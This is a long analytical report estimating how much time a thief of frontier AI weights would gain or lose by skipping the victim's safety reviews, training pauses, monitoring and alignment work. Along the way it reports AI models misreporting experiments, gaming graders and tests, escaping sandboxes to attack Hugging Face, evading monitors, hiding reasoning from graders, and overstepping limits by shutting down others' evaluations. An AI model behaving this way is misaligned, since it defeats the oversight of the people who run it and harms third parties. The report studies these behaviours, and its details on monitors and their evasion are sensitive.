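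OpenAI has added checks that every model must pass. One is a review before staff can use the model, which has been in force since November and is the same kind of check as Anthropic's. This review delays research to the extent that the research is waiting for the new model.

In September, OpenAI proposed safety documentation that would add a gate earlier in the process, during training. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation.

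Writing such a document need not delay training, because safety staff can do most of it while engineers prepare the run. Gathering the evidence could take much longer. In August, OpenAI kept its largest run on hold partly so that it could train smaller models first and study how they behaved. Waiting for such evidence before every large run could add weeks of delay, or almost none if the developer would have trained the smaller models anyway.

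Some delays are much shorter. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A false alarm that stopped a run for four hours would have to happen six times to cost one day. (The monitoring also uses computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work uses, but that is a separate cost.)

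The December proposal would add checks at successive levels of capability, requiring developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open what the threshold would be and how a developer would pass. A thief that ignored such an agreement would gain more speed than a thief does today, because more checks would delay the developers that followed it.

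Sorted this way, the delays look as follows:

| Delay | Days | What stopped | Repair or gate | On the critical path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review, February | 1 | Use of the new model as an agent by most staff | Gate | Yes, though staff still had older models |
| OpenAI's long-running model, before July | Perhaps up to 42 | Limited internal use of one model | Mostly repair | Probably not |
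| OpenAI's first training pause, from July | 14 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Repair | Partly |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest run, to 28 August | 28 to 58, including the 14 above | One large run, while smaller ones continued | Repair, and gathering of evidence | Yes, if the next model needed that run |
| OpenAI's second training pause, 20 September to 1 October | 11 | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Repair | Mostly |
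| Fresh start for one OpenAI research model | The length of the abandoned run | One run | Repair | Unclear |
| OpenAI's review before staff use, in force by November | 1 to 7 (assumed) | Staff use of the new model | Gate | Yes, though staff still have older models |
| Safety documentation before large runs, proposed | 0 to several weeks (assumed) | The run in question | Gate | Only if the evidence isn't ready in time |

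### Days lost per generation

The three estimates below assume a research loop of 120 days, as in the earlier examples, and count each day of review as a full day lost. This overstates the delay whenever staff can keep working with the old model. If the new model makes research only 10 percent faster, it overstates the delay by a factor of about 11. The estimates leave out the pause on the long-running model, because few staff used that model, and the fresh start in September, because the time lost to it is unknown.

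| Estimate | Reviews | Pauses | Days lost per generation | Judgement that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 1 | Pauses like those of 2026 will not recur, or the victim avoids them as Anthropic did |
| Middle | 3 | 10 | 13 | Pauses will recur at OpenAI's recent rate, and half of the stopped time delays the next model |
| High | 7 | 39 | 46 | Every generation brings trouble on the scale of OpenAI's summer, and all of it delays the next model |

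The low estimate is the delay from Anthropic's review alone. It would also apply to OpenAI if the company's repairs last and its new review takes no longer than Anthropic's.

The middle estimate includes three days for the review, to allow for longer test sessions, and ten days for pauses. The pause figure is based on OpenAI's record. The company halted training for 14 days and then for 11 in the five months from July to November, or about 20 days in every 120. The estimate counts only half of those 20 days because a good deal of research continued during the first pause.

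That half is a guess, and the true share could be much smaller or larger. It might be smaller because some of the research that continued probably helped the next model, or larger because the hold on the largest run outlasted the two-week pause. The result also depends on the starting month. If we count from January instead of July, the same 25 days come to about 9 per generation, and the middle estimate falls from 13 days to between 7 and 8. The later months seem the better guide, since OpenAI's models have become more capable and the company expects further pauses.

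The high estimate adds together a week of review, the shortest plausible hold on the largest run (28 days) and the full September pause (11 days). It assumes that the next model depended on the run OpenAI held back, which is possible because that run was for future versions of Astra. The longest plausible hold, 58 days, would raise the total to 76 days. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, despite the September pause and a cancelled model in between. Even if OpenAI worked on several models at once, a loss of 76 days in every generation is hard to reconcile with that pace.

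The middle estimate is the most reasonable starting point for a thief that steals from OpenAI. A thief that steals from Anthropic should gain less time, perhaps one to three days, which is closer to the low estimate, unless Anthropic also starts pausing training.

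## Alignment training and monitoring: time, computing power and staff

Reviews and training pauses stop research outright. Most safety work slows it less visibly, by using some of a developer's chips and staff every day. The time a thief saves by skipping this work depends on what share of those resources it uses and how much faster research would go with that share added.

### Alignment training, from InstructGPT to 2026

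Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (December 2022) reports how long OpenAI took to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI collected prompts, had people write good answers to them and trained the model on those answers. People then compared several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which ones they would prefer. It used the reward model's scores to train the first model further by reinforcement learning. Finally, people evaluated the result. The whole process took about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could get a pretty good model in about three.

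The second pass was faster because OpenAI could reuse much of the code and data. Leike guessed that the alignment work cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. That cost depended little on the model's size, so for a model ten times as large and ten times as expensive to develop, it would have been only 0.5 to 2 percent of the development cost. Leike thought developers would spend more than that, since an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

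Leike did not expect the time saving to last either. InstructGPT's training relied on people who could tell a good answer from a bad one. For tasks that people struggle to judge, developers need new methods, such as having AI systems help with the evaluation, and building the tools for those methods adds back some of the nine months.

Anthropic now trains its models on large numbers of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. The models sometimes find ways to get a high score without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company's defence against this cheating grew from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment. By spring 2026, even this review could not keep up with the number of new environments.

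Two of the repairs took measurable time. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to a nonexistent "reviewer" and adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

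The rollback delayed work by about three days, assuming that the next step had to wait for that run. The delay from the freeze is harder to estimate, because the freeze stopped changes to the environments but not necessarily the training itself. A thief would also want to do much of this work, because broken tasks waste computing power even for a developer who doesn't care about safety.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, so the contrast with OpenAI is smaller than it first appears. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which models practise. By 31 August most of this training was running again,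 though some environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier.

Anthropic hasn't said how much of its training the pause affected. If it lasted three weeks and covered a quarter of the reinforcement learning, it delayed training by at most about five days. Adding the February rollback brings the total delay to eight days from January to August, or about four days per 120-day generation. A thief that stole from Anthropic would then save five to seven days per generation by skipping reviews and pauses, rather than the one to three days estimated from the review alone.

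Few public figures exist for the total length and cost of post-training in 2025 and 2026, but launch dates set a rough limit on the length. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, which is less than Leike's three months. The company now aligns its models much faster, carries over work from one model to the next, or works on several models at once, and it probably does all three.

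The part of post-training that serves alignment is even harder to isolate. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was applying its core alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning on its most capable models. It said it was also improving its reward models so that they penalise unsafe behaviour in every kind of task, and training models to be honest about their actions and limitations. This training happens in the same runs that teach a model to write code. If a tenth of the tasks in a 30-day run served only alignment, removing them would save a thief three days. Removing a penalty from tasks the model has to practise anyway would save almost no time.

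### The price of monitoring

The computing power needed for monitoring is easier to estimate. OpenAI puts it at roughly 20 percent of the inference computing power being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, and reinforcement learning involves a lot of it.

The 20 percent applies to the computing power that OpenAI monitors, not to all of its computing power. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described it as an extra 20 percent burden on "aspects of training", which is less precise than OpenAI's wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing power it monitors. Without that share, we can't calculate how much monitoring adds to the company's total use of computing power.

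Suppose every five units of computing power used to run monitored models require one more unit for the monitors. If a developer uses 50 of every 100 units of its research computing power to run monitored models, the monitors use 10 units, or 10 percent of the total, and the other 40 go to everything else, such as adjusting weights. If only 10 units run monitored models, the monitors use 2 percent. Even a developer that did nothing except run monitored models would use only a sixth of its computing power, or about 17 percent, on monitors.

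OpenAI's system limits its use of computing power by working in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more computing power and examine the model's actions, its visible reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The total computing power needed therefore depends on how often the detectors flag something, and OpenAI says it varies substantially between kinds of work.

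The share of work under monitoring has been rising. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on its internal coding agents and its largest reinforcement learning runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August it has also monitored everything Astra does with tools, including ordinary work for staff. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that monitored work uses half of OpenAI's research computing power, though this is only a guess.

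Anthropic's share may be lower. In July 2026, about 12 percent of its computing power for AI research and development went to AI-driven work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Monitoring only that work at OpenAI's rate would take 2.4 percent of the total. But by the end of August, Anthropic was also running a classifier in its high-risk training environments and had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. Offline monitoring checks records after the event, so it uses chips but doesn't delay the work.

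When monitoring misses something, investigating the incident takes more money and staff time. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face hack. That is small compared with the cost of frontier training, and the researchers' time probably mattered more.

### Safety research: pledges and practice

The 12 percent figure for AI-driven research comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. The paper also gives one of the few public figures for safety's share of a frontier developer's computing power. From 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development.

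The share covers one week at one company, before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. It may well have risen since. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

Promised and proposed shares have been much larger, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives two examples. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent.

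OpenAI's pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it was for a fifth of the chips the company had secured by 2023. If a developer's computing power doubles three times, a fifth of the original stock is only 2.5 percent of the new total, so safety's share can shrink every year without the company breaking its promise.

Percentages like these can also have different denominators. In Gan's main scenario, a developer gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety's share rises to about 9 percent if only the computing power used for research is counted. That figure is the one that matters for a thief, because a thief has no customers to serve.

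Some of what developers count as safety research also makes models more capable. Gan notes that outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and models the spillover separately. A thief that stopped all work labelled "safety" would lose some progress on capabilities, so the useful saving is somewhat less than the full 6 percent.

Figures for staff are less reliable than those for computing power. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. That suggests they are a small share of the companies' technical staff, perhaps a few percent, but the estimate is too rough to give a more precise figure.

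Publication counts are a poor measure of how many people work on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their titles. Companies have commercial reasons to publish their safety research and keep their best capability research secret, so counts like this probably make safety look like a larger part of their work than it is.

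The clearest movement of staff in 2026 was at Anthropic, which temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says the effort began in early April, before the summer's incidents, though Axios reported it on 1 September alongside the company's response to them. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

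Moving those 150 people probably delayed products more than research. Anthropic's product teams stopped developing most new features, which a thief working in secret wouldn't build. But an undisclosed number of researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security, and that would slow the next model. A thief would still want to do some of the security work, to protect the stolen model from other thieves.

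### From a diverted share to lost time

To convert the share of resources spent on safety into time, we need to know how research speed depends on resources. We assume that speed is proportional to resources raised to a power λ. If safety work takes a share *s*, other research gets the remaining 1 − *s*, so it runs at (1 − *s*)^λ times full speed and takes 1/(1 − *s*)^λ times as long.

If λ = 1, speed is proportional to resources, so a developer with half the resources takes twice as long. If λ = 0.5, speed is proportional to the square root of resources, so the same developer takes only about 1.41 times as long. A value below 1 is plausible because developers run their most promising experiments first, so if they lost a tenth of their chips, they would mostly give up the experiments they cared about least.

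The table applies the formula to three shares. The last two columns show how much time an equally equipped thief would save on a victim's 120-day research loop.

| Share diverted to safety | Extra time, λ = 0.5 | Extra time, λ = 1 | Days saved, λ = 0.5 | Days saved, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 12.7 | 24.0 |

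The choice of λ therefore matters about as much as doubling or halving the share, and the published values for AI research come more from models than from measurement. Gan assumes 0.5 for computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45, where labour includes work done by AI systems.

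These values agree fairly well, but Greenblatt's equation gives a higher one if the thief frees both chips and people. λ is about 0.45 if the thief frees only chips and about 0.55 if it frees only people. If it frees the same share of both, the two effects multiply, so the exponents add up and λ is 1.

Tadepalli's argument gives some reason to think computing power matters a good deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have had a strong incentive to add research chips as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for those chips brings AI's share below half. Because this argument relies on a model, it can't confirm the 0.45.

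A single value of λ may also be too simple. Tom's Hardware describes a disagreement between Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, and the research group Epoch AI. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power might not hold back AI-driven progress until a late stage. Epoch AI replies that if chips and intellectual work are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other, progress stalls once the chips run out. In that case λ depends on which input is scarce. Extra chips would increase a developer's speed almost in proportion if it were short of chips, but would do little if it were short of good ideas.

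A thief is quite likely to be short of chips, because the stolen model can provide as much AI labour as the thief has chips to run. If so, the λ for computing power could be well above 0.45.

### Days saved by freeing chips and people

The estimates below use Greenblatt's equation and a 120-day loop. For computing power, the low estimate includes only Anthropic's 6 percent. The middle estimate adds 10 percent for monitoring, based on a guess that half of research computing power runs monitored models. The high estimate assumes heavier monitoring and a much larger safety staff. The staff shares in all three estimates are assumptions.

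| Estimate | Share of computing power | Share of research staff | Days saved per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 2% | 5 |
| Middle | 16% | 5% | 12 |
| High | 20% | 20% | 24 |

The middle estimate combines figures from two companies, and Anthropic's 6 percent may already include some monitoring. If it included all the monitoring, the share of computing power would be nearer 10 percent and the saving about nine days. Alignment training has no separate entry because the computing power it uses is probably part of the 6 percent too.

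Freed resources help only on days when research is running. If reviews and pauses already take 13 of the victim's 120 days, the middle estimate of the saving applies to the other 107 and falls from 12 days to 11. Future savings of this kind are also less uncertain than those from skipping reviews and pauses, because OpenAI might never pause again but will need resources for monitoring as long as it continues.

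The share could become much larger than 20 percent if developers agreed to slow down. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustration in which capability research takes 66 percent of a developer's computing power without such an agreement and 20 percent with one. Much of the difference would go to customers rather than safety work, but a thief that ignored the agreement could still use 66 percent for research. With equal resources, it would need 66 days to do what took the victim 120 days if λ is 0.5, and 36 days if λ is 1.

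## What the thief loses by going without

Dropping the victim's safety work would slow the thief somewhat, because part of that work makes models more useful or prevents failures that waste research time. The estimates so far don't include this loss. It is probably small, perhaps six days per generation, while the thief works with the stolen model, but it could grow to about a month once the thief relies on models it has trained itself.

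### Usefulness

Alignment training did a lot to make language models usable. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, people in OpenAI's human evaluations preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3 also had worked examples in its prompt. (Parameters are the numbers in the weight file.) Alignment training also lowered the first InstructGPT's scores on tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the later training.

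Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, need some of the same treatment. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on reasoning alone. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then added conversational examples and a final round of training to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

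A competent thief would keep most of this training because it needs models that follow instructions and write readable answers, so it would neither save that time nor lose the benefits. It might drop training to refuse harmful requests, but studies disagree about how refusal training affects a model's reasoning.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the most worrying result in *Safety Tax*. They trained an open reasoning model on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. Its average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 to 56.3 percent when the examples included long reasoning, and to 32.5 percent when they were short, direct refusals. The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the loss in performance was almost its only drawback.

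A later paper, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), suggests that much of this loss came from using examples written by another model or a person, in a style unlike that of the model being trained. For one set of refusals, rewriting the examples to fit the model made its average reasoning accuracy 30.2 percent higher than ordinary training on the same set did.

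In *SAVeR²* (November 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the loss. They trained models on safety and reasoning tasks together, and removed the part of any safety update that would have lowered reasoning performance. Across five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the average score rose by 1.5 points for their smallest model, fell by 0.7 for the next and rose by 0.5 for the third. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the score on a knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3 percent.

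Safety training caused some losses that those averages don't show. The middle model of the three smaller ones dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 percent on one coding test. Safety training also raised a model's refusal rate on harmless requests that looked dangerous from under 5 percent to 22 percent, even with extra training to prevent it. Those refusals would annoy a security researcher, but few requests in ordinary AI research look dangerous.

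Other recent work broadly agrees with Sun and colleagues. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic alignment data to pretraining only marginally affects general abilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one necessarily reduces the other. Frontier developers have good reason to use the better methods, so a thief that skips refusal training probably gains or loses no more than a day or two. The estimates below assume no effect on usefulness.

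### Unreliable research results

A research assistant that misreports its work can waste far more time than one that scores a point lower on a test. Anthropic's testers saw an early version of Mythos Preview invent input data, claim to have completed steps it had not, and knowingly submit incorrect proofs for hard mathematical problems. Anthropic notes that the model's competence made this misreporting harder to spot.

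The model also gamed tests meant to measure its research ability. In one, it had to speed up a program that trains a language model. It moved the relevant computation outside the timed section, which left almost nothing to time. In another, it had to build a forecasting model, and it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the affected trials and had people check the best scores by hand.

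A third case looks more like everyday research. After improving a program's speed, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. The program typically took about 7.58 microseconds. When one run took 7.473, the model recorded it as a new best, although its notes described the method as "same code, lucky measurement". A researcher who trusted the record would have believed in a 1.4 percent improvement that did not exist.

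Such errors waste the work that produced them and any work built on them. If a share *f* of the successes a model reports are false, and each false one wastes *w* times the effort of an ordinary result before anyone notices, the extra work is roughly *f* × *w*. If dropping alignment work makes one more result in every hundred false, and each wastes five times the effort of an ordinary result, research takes 5 percent longer, or six more days on a 120-day loop.

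Both inputs are guesses, since nobody has published how often such results mislead a whole research programme. But an estimate based on the computing power needed to check results gives a similar answer. If the thief used an extra tenth of its computing power to repeat experiments, and research speed scales with computing power to the exponent of 0.45 used earlier, the thief would lose about five days.

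False results matter much less where a program can check them. A proof checker rejects a wrong mathematical proof written in a formal language, so the error wastes only minutes. Code that has to pass a good set of tests is almost as safe. However, the timing and forecasting tests were automatic too, and the model gamed both. An automatic check is only reliable if the model can't tamper with it or pass it without doing what the check was meant to test.

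Much AI research takes a lot of compute to check. A new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and the only way to find out may be a large training run. A thief with few chips can do fewer such runs, so one false result could set it back more than it would set back the victim.

Anthropic's alignment training had not solved these problems either. Several full-time employees had worked for months on related faults, such as wrong answers to direct questions. The thief therefore loses only the difference between an imperfectly honest model and a less honest one.

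### Accidents

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best-documented example of how a badly contained model can harm its owner. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models looked for the solutions online, broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that investigated the incident with METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

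*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigation took 3 million hours of chip time and that OpenAI used AI agents to search more than 7 billion log entries. That much work would occupy a cluster of 100,000 chips for 30 hours, but a thief with 20,000 chips would need more than six days. Forlini adds that OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget. A thief would almost certainly have to do the same.

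OpenAI also had to rebuild the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. The company says in its technical report that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and that on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and the models derived from it. It also locked the weights away. A thief in that position would have to give up its best research model or keep using one that had just broken into the thief's own systems.

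A quick fix might not save much time. The agents' activity knocked out a shared software server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired what it found and restarted its hacking tests three days later, and the next day agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet. One team had seen the earlier message board in late May, and a security alert on 27 June led staff to the same activity, but the staff on call advised that the tests could continue. A thief that employed fewer people to watch its models would probably miss more warnings like these.

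The attack used computing power without improving the models' results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

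The behaviour began in ordinary training, before the test of dangerous abilities in which the incident happened. On 8 May, an agent that needed files for a spreadsheet task tried to get around its internet restrictions, and four days later another left a note asking other agents for a missing file. A thief would skip the test but would still need similar training to make its models good at long tasks.

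OpenAI also had a large safety effort and suffered the accident anyway. But the thief's loss is again the difference that safety work makes, which seems to be large here. The company's monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In a later evaluation, the instructions and software that surround its models in public products cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These figures come from a company defending its safeguards, but they suggest that some precautions that take fairly little work prevent very damaging accidents.

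### Exposure

An accident inside the thief's own systems delays its work, while one that reaches other people's systems could reveal the theft. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). But its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, which helped connect the two companies' findings four days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had also gone to the FBI.

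OpenAI could admit what had happened and work with Hugging Face, the company it had harmed. It still faced bad publicity ahead of a planned stock market listing, and Hugging Face's chief executive asked it for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of the agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A thief has much more to lose, because investigators who traced such an attack to it might discover that it held a stolen model and where it was running it.

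But exposure is far from certain. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Claude models had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April. Anthropic found out only in July, when the news about OpenAI prompted it to look.

If a thief that does no safety work has one serious accident every three generations, and loses 15 days each time to investigation, repairs and lost models, it loses an average of five days per generation. If one in ten of these accidents also exposes the thief, and exposure sets it back a whole 120-day generation, the average rises by four days, to nine. The exposure estimate is less reliable than the accident estimate because it depends on how the victim and its government respond.

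### Sabotage by a misaligned model

The models in these incidents were trying to finish their tasks, though in unwelcome ways. A misaligned model might also have goals of its own and work against the people using it. It could do research badly on purpose, hide flaws in code or shape its successor to share its goals. Checks that catch careless cheating might not catch this, because a capable saboteur would try to pass them. A thief that had dropped both alignment tests and monitoring would struggle to notice the sabotage. A single well-chosen flaw in a large training run could then set the thief back by more time than it had saved over several generations of models.

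Some evidence suggests that current models have some of what sabotage would require. An early version of Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. Testers also started Mythos Preview partway through a record in which it had already sabotaged its safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found the model considering how a grader would score it without writing this in its visible reasoning. In one case, the model also considered how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

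There is no good evidence that a frontier model has sabotaged its developer's research in pursuit of a long-term goal. Anthropic monitored internal use and found no deliberate underperformance or long-running deception. When Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in training, it used the access only to complete its task. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident sometimes tried to fool automated graders, but saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. A few agents refused to join the attack. The behavior closest to sabotage was partly an attempt to limit the harm, since some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

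These findings are less reassuring than they look. In about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, so the model may behave differently elsewhere. Nearly all the evidence also comes from models whose developers worked hard on alignment, so we can infer little from it about a frontier model that a thief had trained without such work.

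The Center for AI Safety reads the attack on Hugging Face as a demonstration of misalignment and warns that more determined models could cause a catastrophe. That is a reasonable concern about future models, but it isn't an estimate of how much research time a thief would lose to sabotage. If the chance of losing a whole generation is 1 percent, the expected loss is 1.2 days, and at 5 percent it is six days. Neither figure includes the possibility that the thief permanently loses control of its models, which would harm many other people and can't be expressed as an average number of days.

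### Inherited alignment

The strongest reason to expect the thief to lose little at first is that the stolen weights already contain the results of the victim's alignment training. If the victim's model reports its experiments honestly, the stolen copy will too. The thief can therefore use the model about as safely as the victim could, except that it lacks the victim's systems for monitoring and isolating the model.

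How good this inheritance is depends on the date of the theft. The thief in these estimates would have taken Mythos Preview in its version of 24 February, before Anthropic made some of its most effective training changes. When a researcher asked one early version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to everyone else. A thief with the February file would have the less careful model and none of the later corrections. (The inheritance might also work against the thief, if the model recognised what it was being used for and refused to help.)

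Further training can weaken the inherited safety behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that a model gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of harmful questions before others trained it to reason and 60.4 percent afterwards. Two other reasoning models built from the same original did so for 50.7 and 29.5 percent, so the effect varies widely. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also describes how training for reasoning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

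A model's willingness to answer harmful questions is only a rough guide to whether it will report its experiments honestly. OpenAI's review of its own training is more relevant. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program got access to the original and copied it. The copy received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. A thief that trained a successor on flawed tasks without checking for such tricks would teach it to cheat.

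The problem may also get worse with each generation. In its assessment of its own models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that this kind of cheating becomes harder to reduce as models advance. OpenAI's Astra shows that the trend can be reversed. Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra never took the opportunity to cheat in the hacking tests described earlier. But that followed extensive alignment work, from pretraining to more careful grading, and a thief that skipped this work could not count on the same result.

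If the thief pretrained a new model, its weights would start without any of the victim's alignment training. The thief could use the stolen model to write examples of good behaviour for the new one, much as researchers already use larger models to produce safety data for smaller ones. That would pass on some of the alignment, but it would also be alignment training and would take the thief time.

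### Keeping the useful checks

A thief could keep the parts of the victim's safety work that protect the thief's own research, such as finding broken training tasks, checking important results and isolating risky experiments. It might also copy OpenAI's practice of rewarding a model for saying that a task is impossible, which saves computing time that the model would otherwise waste. It could still drop refusal training, tests of whether the model helps with weapons, outside testing and most documentation.

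The weights contain neither the victim's monitors nor its repaired training tasks, so the thief would have to build its own. If the checks took 5 percent of its computing power, they would add about three days to each generation at the exponent of 0.45.

The table applies these assumptions to a 120-day loop and counts only the thief's losses in excess of the victim's. In the first generation, the stolen model does the work. By the third, the thief is using the stolen model's second successor, having trained both successors itself.

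| Loss, in days per generation | First generation | Third, with no safety work | Third, with useful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower usefulness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable results | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| Accidents and exposure | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Sabotage | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Cost of the checks | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 33 | 18 |

The three columns assume that an extra third of a percent, 3 percent and 1 percent of results are false, and that each false result wastes five times the effort spent producing it. The first generation has a third of the accident risk estimated above, and useful checks halve that risk. The chance that sabotage ruins a generation is 1, 5 and 3 percent in the three columns.

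The growth between the first and third generations is better supported than any single number in the table. The estimate depends most on how quickly the thief notices false results. If each false result wasted only twice the effort spent producing it, the middle column's loss from unreliable results would fall from 18 days to seven, and its total loss from 33 days to 22.

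## Adding up the gain when people set the pace of research

The net gain from skipping safety work is the time saved minus the losses from going without it. For a thief with as much computing power as its victim, the net gain is probably positive at first, since the thief gains about three weeks per model generation before losses. A thief with half as much computing power falls more than a month behind in every generation, even if it skips all safety work. Both results assume that people still direct the research and that a generation takes months.

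### The cycle-time formula

Suppose the victim spends time *R* on research and training for its next model, and gates and pauses on the critical path add time *G*. The generation then takes *R* + *G*.

The thief skips the gates, so *G* disappears. It also returns to research the share *s* of computing power that the victim spends on safety, which shortens *R* to *R* × (1 − *s*)^λ. (λ is the exponent that relates resources to speed.) If the thief has only a fraction *c* of the victim's research computing power, the work takes 1/*c*^λ times as long. Last comes *L*, the time the thief loses by going without safety work:

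thief's generation = *R* × (1 − *s*)^λ / *c*^λ + *L*

The inputs below are illustrative, but some evidence supports each one except *c*, which starts at 1 to isolate the effect of skipping safety work.

| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *R*, research and training | 5 months | Intervals between flagship launches in 2025 |
| *G*, gates on the critical path | Half a month | The middle estimate for OpenAI, 13 days per generation |
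| *s*, share spent on safety | 10% | Anthropic's 6 percent, and 16 percent once monitoring is added |
| λ | 0.5 | Gan's assumption, close to Greenblatt's 0.45 |
| *c*, thief's computing power | 1 | None |
| *L*, time lost | 0, then two weeks | Estimates of 6 days in the first generation and up to 33 in the third |

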